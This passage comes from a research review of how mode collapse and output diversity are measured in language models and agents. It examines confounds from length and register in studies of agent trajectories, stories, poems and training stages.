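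Length is also a problem because it varies with the agent and with whether the run succeeds. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 120 runs by three agents. The runs averaged 34 steps for RepairAgent, 29 for OpenHands and 6 for AutoCodeRover. RepairAgent's successful runs averaged 22 steps and its failed ones 40, the limit at which the software stops it. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

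Part of this gap comes from harder tasks, which take more steps and fail more often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agents within each of 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The successful agents took 10% more steps. A comparison of diversity therefore needs the same tasks for every model, or it will partly measure task difficulty.

### Coding a run as a sequence of actions

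The first step is to remove the environment's text and keep the model's choices. Bouzenia and Pradel split each log into thoughts, actions and results, then sorted the actions into eight categories: exploring files, locating code, searching, reproducing the bug, proposing a fix, running tests, refactoring and explaining. They categorised known tools automatically and the other actions by hand, leaving out the 8.3% that fitted no category.

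They then counted sequences of four actions, the equivalent of 4-grams of words. Successful RepairAgent runs tended to alternate fixes with exploring or explaining, while failed runs often proposed one fix after another. These counts need the same length correction as word counts, because a run of 34 steps contains 31 such sequences and a run of 6 steps contains 3.

The counts also depend on what counts as the same action. Four fixes in a row are one action repeated four times under these categories, even if each fix changes a different file. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured agreement at two levels, using 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks such as scheduling a meeting. For the order of the tools, the measure was

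similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer sequence

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Similarity averaged 0.87 between runs of the same task. The arguments, meaning the values that the model passes to a tool, overlapped by only 0.69 on average.

Much of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. But researchers cannot always ignore arguments. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that "go to" makes up 41% to 60% of the steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and only the argument shows where the agent went. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the models used 173 to 227 different commands, so the names alone distinguished many operations. A sensible rule is to treat two actions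 as the same if the environment would respond to them in the same way.

Letting a model invent the categories is riskier. In *Beyond Quantity*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model label the reasoning in each run without a fixed list. The entropy of the labels was 8.97 for their training data and 5.42 for a baseline. The smaller of their two training sets had 500 runs, and 500 runs with all different labels would have an entropy of 8.97 bits. If the training data's score comes from that set, the model gave almost every run its own label, and the score is weak evidence of how many kinds of reasoning there were.

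### Entropy over paths and tools

Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, applies Shannon entropy to coded runs:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In action entropy, pᵢ is the share of one type of action. In tool entropy it is the share of one tool, and in trajectory entropy, or path entropy, it is the share of one complete path, such as "search, read, answer". Arigbabu tested the measures on artificial runs by four types of agent, with six tasks and three runs per task:

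| Agent | Average steps | Action entropy | Path entropy | Tool entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches | 3.22 | 1.78 | 1.53 | 0 |
| Searches and writes code | 4.11 | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.72 |
| Plans, then executes | 4.89 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The agent that answers directly takes the same two steps in every run, so its path entropy is 0. Its action entropy is still 1 bit because the two steps differ. Action entropy can therefore reflect variety within a run, and in this table it rises with the number of steps.

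Path entropy compares runs, but these figures pool six tasks. An agent that always took the same path on a given task could still score up to 2.6 bits (log₂ 6). Researchers should calculate path entropy separately for each task and check whether the same few paths recur on every task, as in template collapse.

The way software records runs can also determine the measured diversity. Arigbabu ran a study-planning agent in two versions, built with different software and different models. Both had an action entropy of 2.322 bits and a path entropy of 0. Any log that lists the same five steps once per run would give these values, since log₂ 5 is 2.322. Arigbabu attributes the match to the shared logging format and does not conclude that the two versions behaved identically.

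Path entropy has a more basic problem with length. An agent that can choose among four actions at every step has 1,024 possible paths of 5 steps and more than a trillion of 20 steps. Suppose two agents have the same habits. At every step, each takes its usual action with probability 0.8 and an alternative with probability 0.2, whatever it did before. One needs 5 steps for its task and the other needs 20.

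| | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True path entropy (bits) | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Average path entropy measured from ten runs | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Measured path entropy divided by steps | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Chance that two choices at the same step differ | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The longer runs have four times the path entropy, although the agents are equally variable at every step. Ten runs are too few to measure this difference, because path entropy estimated from ten runs cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the 20-step agent reaches that limit almost every time. Dividing the estimate by the number of steps then makes the 20-step agent look less diverse. Only the measure in the last row gives the two agents equal diversity.

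Counting distinct paths, as *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) does, has the same limit. Ma and colleagues tested whether this count could predict which tasks an agent would solve. On AppWorld, where runs averaged 16 to 28 steps, the count did no better than chance, probably because nearly all of a task's ten runs followed different paths.

### Disagreement at a single state

The measure in the last row requires several choices from the same situation. Researchers can get them by returning to a state in a finished run and having the model choose again many times. If n_u of n fresh samples choose action u, then

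disagreement = 1 − Σ n_u(n_u − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Disagreement among samples is the Gini-Simpson index, computed on actions instead of words. If 24 of 32 samples choose one action and 8 choose another, the disagreement is 1 − (24 × 23 + 8 × 7) / (32 × 31), or 0.39.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula on a small model trained on ALFWorld. The researchers collected eight runs for each of 32 tasks, which gave 256 runs with 2,181 decisions. They chose one run per task at random, then two steps from that run, and drew 32 fresh samples at each of the 64 resulting states. A step in a run of length T therefore had a selection probability of

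(1/8) × (2/T)

which is 5% in a 5-step run and 1.25% in a 20-step run. Each chosen run contributes two steps whatever its length, so long runs don't dominate the average. Drawing steps from the whole pool would answer a different question, namely how variable the average decision is rather than the average run.

All 32 samples had the same action at 41 of the 64 states. Disagreement averaged about 0.14 across all states. The model may still take other actions at the 41 states with zero disagreement, since 32 samples would miss an action with a 2% probability about half the time.

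The study also compared the two states from each run. Disagreement averaged 0.18 at the state where the tokens of the model's original response had been less predictable, and 0.10 at the other. The model's probabilities therefore partly indicate where its actions vary, but the relationship is loose. Disagreement was higher at the less predictable state in 11 runs, lower in 5 and equal in 16.

A random sample of steps can miss the decisions that matter most. In Yagubyan's study, 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. Two steps picked at random from a 20-step run have only a 10% chance of including the first step. Sampling the opening steps separately would help.

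This method requires an environment that researchers can restore exactly, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible on a live website. Ma and colleagues instead look for states that several ordinary runs happen to share. In ALFWorld, two states match if the agent is in the same place, sees and holds the same things, can take the same actions and has moved the same objects. At each shared state, they calculate the fraction of pairs of runs that chose the same action. They prove that the expected value of this fraction is Σ pᵢ², so subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the same disagreement measure.

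In one example, ten runs all succeed in putting a salt shaker on a cabinet. Five start by looking around and five go straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs (0.44) take the same action at the first state. Once the runs reach a second countertop, they all take the same actions.

Ma and colleagues also combine the states into one score per task, but that score is less suitable for measuring diversity because it is affected by run length. It counts a state that only one run reached as having no agreement, although there is no other run to compare it with, and longer runs have more chances to reach such states. The effect of length may help the score predict failure, since failed ALFWorld tasks averaged 46 to 48 steps and successful ones 15 to 23.

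### Comparing whole runs by descriptors

Disagreement at single states does not show whether an agent can use several overall strategies. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes each run by a list of shares, such as the share of its movements that went to each location. The researcher chooses which shares to measure based on which differences matter for the task.

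They use only successful runs and compare every pair. With zᵢ for the descriptor of run i, the similarity of two runs is

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−|zᵢ − zⱼ|² / 10)

and the diversity of n successful runs is

D = det(K + 0.0001 × I)^(1/n)

where I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, measures the volume that the runs span. It is close to zero if the runs are nearly identical and grows as they spread out. The exponent 1/n is meant to make groups of different sizes comparable.

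The diversity score D still depends on the number of successful runs in each group. Two identical runs score 0.014, while eight identical runs score 0.0004. An agent that fails more often leaves fewer successful runs in each group, which can raise its score even if those runs are identical. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to vary its locations, D rose from 0.0025 to 0.0079, but the model's success rate fell from 91.6% to 87.8%, so some of the increase could come from smaller groups. Drawing the same number of successful runs for every task would remove this effect.

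The average distance between pairs of descriptors does not depend on group size in this way. In a version of the model trained on that measure, the average distance rose from 0.086 to 0.132. When asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the ordinary model took the same route in seven of eight runs, while the new version took three different routes. Both versions completed the task in every run.

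Shares can still depend on run length because they vary more between short runs. For the two agents with 80/20 habits, the typical distance between the action shares of two runs is 0.36 with 5 steps and 0.18 with 20. This error makes short runs look more diverse, whereas path entropy makes long runs look more diverse. It is unlikely to explain the improvement in Fu and colleagues' pairwise version, because its successful runs were slightly longer, averaging 9.7 steps compared with 9.2 before. Shares also don't record order, so an agent that visits the kitchen and then the bedroom gets the same location descriptor as one that visits them in reverse.

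### Compression distance between an agent's posts

Some agents mainly write messages, and coding their actions would reduce every message to "post". Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, studied comments on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. For each agent, they compared random pairs of its own comments using the normalized compression distance. With C for the compressed size of a text and xy for two texts joined together,

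distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is near 0 if y repeats x, because joining them adds little to the compressed size, and near 1 if x and y share nothing. Of the agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% had an average distance of 0.8 or more, which Shekkizhar and Earle interpret as high variation.

However, the median comment had only 22 tokens, and the fixed overhead in compressed files makes short texts look more similar than they are. If the overhead is 20 bytes, two unrelated comments that compress to 100 bytes each, overhead included, compress to 180 bytes together, giving a distance of 0.80. With the same overhead, two unrelated texts of 1,000 compressed bytes each have a distance of 0.98. Shekkizhar and Earle call the measure unreliable for short texts when they compare comments with the posts above them, and use word overlap instead. The same problem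 affects comparisons between an agent's own comments.

Varied wording was also a poor indicator of substance. About 65% of comments shared no more vocabulary with the post they replied to than with random posts, and a language model classified 28% of a sample as spam. Researchers applying compression to transcripts of tool-using agents would need to remove the tool results first and compare messages of similar length.

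### When low diversity is competence

Some of the variety in an agent's runs comes from failures, just as some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes. Comparing only successful runs, with equal numbers per task, keeps a higher success rate from being mistaken for mode collapse.

Agreement among successful runs may also be desirable. If only one sequence of tools works, always using it is not mode collapse. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that successful runs of a task tend to converge on a common set of tools, and that runs that stray from this set are more likely to fail. In Yagubyan's study, runs were correct 90% of the time where tool order was most consistent and 61% of the time where it was least consistent.

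But an agent can be consistent without being competent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Ma and colleagues found tasks that an agent failed in all ten runs while behaving very consistently. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports two programming agents that each solved about a quarter of their tasks but had consistency scores of 0.81 and 0.07. This gap appeared only when the researchers weighted behaviours by how well they predicted success.

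To tell competence from collapse, researchers need tasks with several known good solutions. Fu and colleagues selected 15 ALFWorld tasks with two verified solutions each, which used different locations and differed by at most two steps. Under normal conditions, the ordinary agent succeeded in 99.2% of runs and the agent trained for varied routes in 97.5%. When users ruled out one of the locations, the ordinary agent's success rate fell to 77.1% and the other's to 85.4%. The results were similar when a location became unavailable (77.9% against 85.4%). On these tasks, relying on one route was a disadvantage that could not be detected from the normal success rate.

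## How much mode collapse remains once length and register are controlled?

Most reports of mode collapse concern stories, poems and chat answers, and few control for both length and register. For some findings, though, the published numbers are detailed enough to check whether length or register could explain the result.

### Lighthouses per million words

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, found a lighthouse in half of 20,000 model-written stories. They sent each of five short requests, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times to each of four models: a small Olmo reasoning model, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions, such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse".

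Longer texts are more likely to contain any given word, so the percentage of texts that contain it is hard to compare between model stories and much longer human writing. Hamilton and Mimno used 2,700 recent novels, which average about 106,000 words, while the models' stories average 640. "Lighthouse" occurs 5.5 times per million words in the novels. If those occurrences were spread at random, about 44% of the novels would contain the word, not far below the 51% of model stories that do. But the models used it 3,005 times per million words, about 550 times the novelists' rate.

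Rates also give an estimate of the effect of register. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, "lighthouse" occurs 3.5 times per million words in non-fiction and 4.6 times in fiction. "Keeper" rises from 6.3 to 14.7 and "Mara" from 2.5 to 8.7. These words are therefore at most 3.5 times as common in fiction as in non-fiction, so a difference between two kinds of fiction is unlikely to produce a factor of 550.

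In a rate, one story that mentions its lighthouse 20 times counts as much as 20 stories that mention one once, so it helps to also compare the share of stories that contain the word, using texts of similar length. Hamilton and Mimno also counted the words in 272,600 human stories from Reddit, which average about 675 words. Of these, 235 (0.09%) contain "lighthouse". The Reddit writers were answering specific prompts, and a prompt about dragons leaves less room for a lighthouse than "Tell me a story" does. That could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of almost 600.

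The figure of 88.3% is less informative because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in the models' stories, so the list was bound to fit those stories well. In human stories, the 11 most common names, places and professions might also cover a large share of those stories.

Pooling the four models hides how much each one repeats itself. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words and Claude used it 9 times, while GPT favoured "Mara" and Olmo favoured "Elara". Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Each story has one title whatever its length, so length cannot inflate that share. That share limits Claude's effective number of titles at order 2 to at most 3.2, however varied the other 44% are.

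"Lighthouse" occurs almost 2,000 times per million words in the stories Olmo wrote, but 10 times per million in the stories in its post-training data, so Olmo did not simply copy those stories.

### A million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) controlled register by specifying it in the prompts. They had 19 models write a prompt for each combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics, then gave all the prompts to 16 open-weight models, which wrote 1.1 million poems.

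The word overlap between two poems is the number of content words they share divided by the number of different content words in the two together. For pairs of poems by one model in the same form and on the same topic, the models' average overlaps ranged from 0.096 to 0.148. All were higher than the average for poems by randomly chosen models with the same form and topic, so each model has some habits of its own.

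Comparisons between forms are less reliable because this overlap depends on length. Haiku had the highest average, at 0.159, but two haiku with eight content words each have an overlap of 1/15, or 0.07, if they share only the word for their topic. One shared word between two poems with 60 content words each gives an overlap of 0.008.

Poem length doesn't inflate the counts of opening phrases, since every poem has exactly one opening. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B began 7.9% of its poems with "in the hush". These poems covered many forms and topics, so a shared form or subject doesn't explain the repetition. The models also repeated titles, although the prompts asked for the poem alone. Eleven models together wrote 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

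Matthews and Hamilton also compared the models with 1,442 published human poems. Counting each word once per poem, they found that the most common 1% of content words accounted for 46% to 62% of word occurrences in the models' poems, compared with 25% in the human ones. However, each model wrote about 49 times as many poems as the human collection contains, and this measure depends on the size of the collection. For example, a poet's 100 most common words might make up 40% of the total in any collection. Those words are the top 1% if the collection has 10,000 different words. If a larger collection has 40,000, the top 1% contains 400 words and must have a higher share, even though the poet's habits are the same. A fair comparison would draw 1,442 poems from each model, with the same mix of forms as the human collection.

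In the large collection, even the least varied model rhymed 3,794 different words, so Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy rather than incapable. The models' rhyme diversity, measured by Hill numbers, is high at order 0 but much lower at higher orders.

### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They reported high similarity both among a single model's answers and between the answers of different models, where average cosine similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Sampling at a temperature of 2 with a method designed to increase variety helped only a little, and 61% of similarities still exceeded 0.8.

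These averages include similarity that comes from shared length, format and subject. Two results described earlier exclude part of it. When Davey and colleagues cut answers to 500 characters, the gap between models and people barely shrank. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted only answers with a single metaphor for time, the river was still the dominant one. The river count controls for both length and register, but it covers only one request.

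Some of the original requests already restrict length and register. When asked for a two- or three-sentence description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that such matches occur but not how often.

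### Which training stage is responsible?

In an early comparison of training stages, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less diverse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following.

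Karouzos and colleagues measured how diversity changed at each stage of Olmo 3's training. In the line that learned to reason from two teacher models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's embedding-based diversity, DPO removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the line with more varied data, the three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

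Register is a serious alternative explanation for the first drop, because supervised fine-tuning is where a model learns to write like an assistant. The diversity scores for stories show how much depends on that stage:

| Training line | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Varied data | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |

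In the two lines, 88% and 78% of the total fall occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The later falls, of 17% and 27% relative to the fine-tuned models, are smaller but easier to interpret because the models being compared are all assistants writing stories.

The models that skipped supervised fine-tuning kept nearly all of the base model's diversity on stories, but a model judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. It is therefore unclear whether they kept a wide range of plots or simply continued to write like base models.

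Karouzos and colleagues conclude that length does not explain their results, but their check is weak. They averaged length and diversity over all 13 models for each task, then compared the tasks. For example, answers to one set of maths problems and one set of factual questions had similar lengths (137 and 142 words) but very different diversity (0.128 and 0.262). This comparison shows that diversity does not consistently rise or fall with answer length across tasks, but not whether the base model and the assistants wrote answers of different lengths to the same prompt.

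The Olmo study's choice of encoder, a version of mpnet, is more reassuring. When Liu and Shu cut forum comments to between 10 and 150 words, mpnet's average cosine changed by less than 0.03. Average diversity in the Olmo study fell by about 0.2, so length would have to matter far more in longer answers to explain most of the drop.

### Removing the reasoning trace

The models in the reasoning line write a trace before each answer, which might itself narrow the answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues supplied an empty trace so the models had to answer directly. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss comes from the models' weights, not the format.

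Their own scores for summaries do not fit that conclusion:

| Summaries of | Base model | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Removing the trace restored most of the lost diversity in summaries of Reddit posts, but it also made the summaries worse. A model judge preferred 13% of them to the human-written summaries, down from 38% with the trace. The added diversity may therefore come from mistakes, or from a change in length. On the other 12 tasks, removing the trace changed diversity by less than 0.06 in either direction, so the conclusion holds better there.

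Training designed to preserve diversity may leave some repeated patterns. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after such training. Labels for emotional arc and opening type should depend less on length than word counts or embeddings do.

### The effect of the chat template

Software normally wraps a user's request in a chat template, which adds markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this wrapping reduces diversity by giving five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so training cannot explain any difference between them.

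Diversity was higher without the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story endings from Llama 3 8B, removing the template doubled embedding-based diversity from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones raised diversity only modestly. Even with plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, diversity was lower than with the request alone.

Length and register could both contribute to the embedding results. In a test on news writing, output lengths varied more without the template. A model given a bare request may also continue it as a document, as base models do, instead of replying.

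Some of the tests avoid the length problem by reducing each output to one label. Yun and colleagues requested 1,024 book recommendations in each format and had GPT-4o extract one title from each. For Llama 3, the entropy of the titles rose from 1.49 with the template to 4.03 without it. These appear to be ordinary entropies, because the paper's formula would give values below 1. If they are in nats, the effective number of books rose from about 4 to 56. Qwen's recommendations, however, became slightly less varied without the template.

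Prompt templates complicate comparisons between base models and assistants. If a researcher gives the base model a bare request and the assistant a templated one, the difference between their outputs combines the effects of training and the template.

### Variety among usable outputs

A user gains nothing from a varied set of unusable answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore proposed effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs that meet a quality threshold. Its simplest form is

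effective semantic diversity = different valid outputs / all outputs

The test used 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results. This comparison ignores the length and style of the code, so it controls for both confounders unusually well.

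Preference-tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. Their valid programs collapsed onto fewer patterns, but they produced so many more valid programs that the total usable variety rose.

The measured size of that collapse depends on how the valid programs are compared. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 10 are valid and all different, while a tuned model writes 80 valid programs of 40 kinds, two of each. The ratio of kinds to valid programs falls from 1 to 0.5. But a random sample of 10 valid programs from the tuned model would contain 9.4 kinds on average, compared with the base model's 10, so there is almost no narrowing at equal sample size. Shypula and colleagues recognised this problem and switched to comparing pairs of programs.

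Their pairwise formula has a different flaw, because as printed it counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. If 8 of 16 programs crash and the other 8 are identical, 64 of the 120 pairs count as different and the score is 0.53, although the user has only one distinct working program. If all 16 work and are identical, the score is 0.

The study found the same advantage for preference-tuned models in creative writing, but in that test a language model judged both quality and similarity. Model judges often favour longer answers, so length could have contributed to the result. Jain and colleagues agree that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may be partly an artefact, which they attribute to definitions of both that ignore the task.

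### When models are more varied than people

Skobelev, Fithian and Han compare a model with a specific human population. They start from the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and calculate

collision ratio = C for the model / C for people

Because 1/C is the effective number of answers at order 2, a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people, which is called over-dispersion.

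Their first test on human data used three large opinion surveys. They gave each of four small instruction-tuned models a description of a demographic group and a survey question, then measured the probability the model assigned to each listed answer. Three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning the models' effective number of answers was about one-third to two-thirds of the human number. The answer options were fixed, so neither length nor register could have produced this result.

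Fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers or more reversed this collapse, bringing the median ratios of all four models within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller amounts could do harm. On one survey, the ratio for the model that had started closest to the human level temporarily rose to 2.2.

The second test compared the structure of Python programs. Before fine-tuning, both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied, with the four models' median ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. Skobelev and colleagues ignored comments, formatting and variable names, which removes much of the difference in style. However, the human programs had all passed the site's tests, whereas the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid Python. Some of the models' extra variety may therefore come from wrong solutions.

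Program length also affects measured diversity. The similarity of two programs is 1 − E/S, where E is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other and S is their combined size. Turning a program with 50 parts into one with 150 takes at least 100 edits, so their similarity cannot exceed 0.5. A model that writes programs of very different lengths will look more diverse for that reason alone.

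Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. A model that predicts human answers almost perfectly must therefore be almost as diverse as humans. But this guarantee is little use for long texts, because divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token story has a divergence of 10 nats. The limit on the gap is then 3.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

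### Which findings survive?

The table sorts the findings by how well the evidence excludes each confounder.

| Finding | Length controlled? | Register controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| **Survive both controls** | | |
| Models overuse "lighthouse" in stories | Yes, rates per million words and stories of similar length | Yes, comparison with other fiction |
| Models reuse openings in poems | Yes, one opening per poem | Yes, specified poetic forms |
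| Models compare time to a river | Yes, one label per answer | Yes, only answers with one metaphor |
| Some models give too narrow a range of survey answers | Yes, fixed options | Yes, fixed options |
| Preference-tuned models' valid programs are less varied | Yes, comparison of results | Yes, comparison of results |
| **Survive one control** | | |
| Chat templates narrow most models' recommendations | Yes, one label per answer | No |
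| Models' answers are more alike than people's | Yes, first 500 characters | No |
| Olmo's stories narrow further after supervised fine-tuning | No | Largely, assistants compared with assistants |
| **Not yet checked for either** | | |
| Olmo's stories narrow sharply from base model to assistant | Only across tasks | No |
| Different models give similar answers across many requests | No | No |
| Preference-tuned models write a wider range of good stories | No | No |

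Most research on mode collapse compares a base model with its assistant, and this comparison is among the least controlled for length and register. Measures based on token probabilities do not solve the problem, because canopy entropy grows with length and the published tests of progressive conditional surprise on training stages used responses of at most 100 tokens. We therefore cannot yet tell how much of the 62% loss in Olmo's reasoning line comes from a narrower range of ideas, how much from a change of register, and how much from length.
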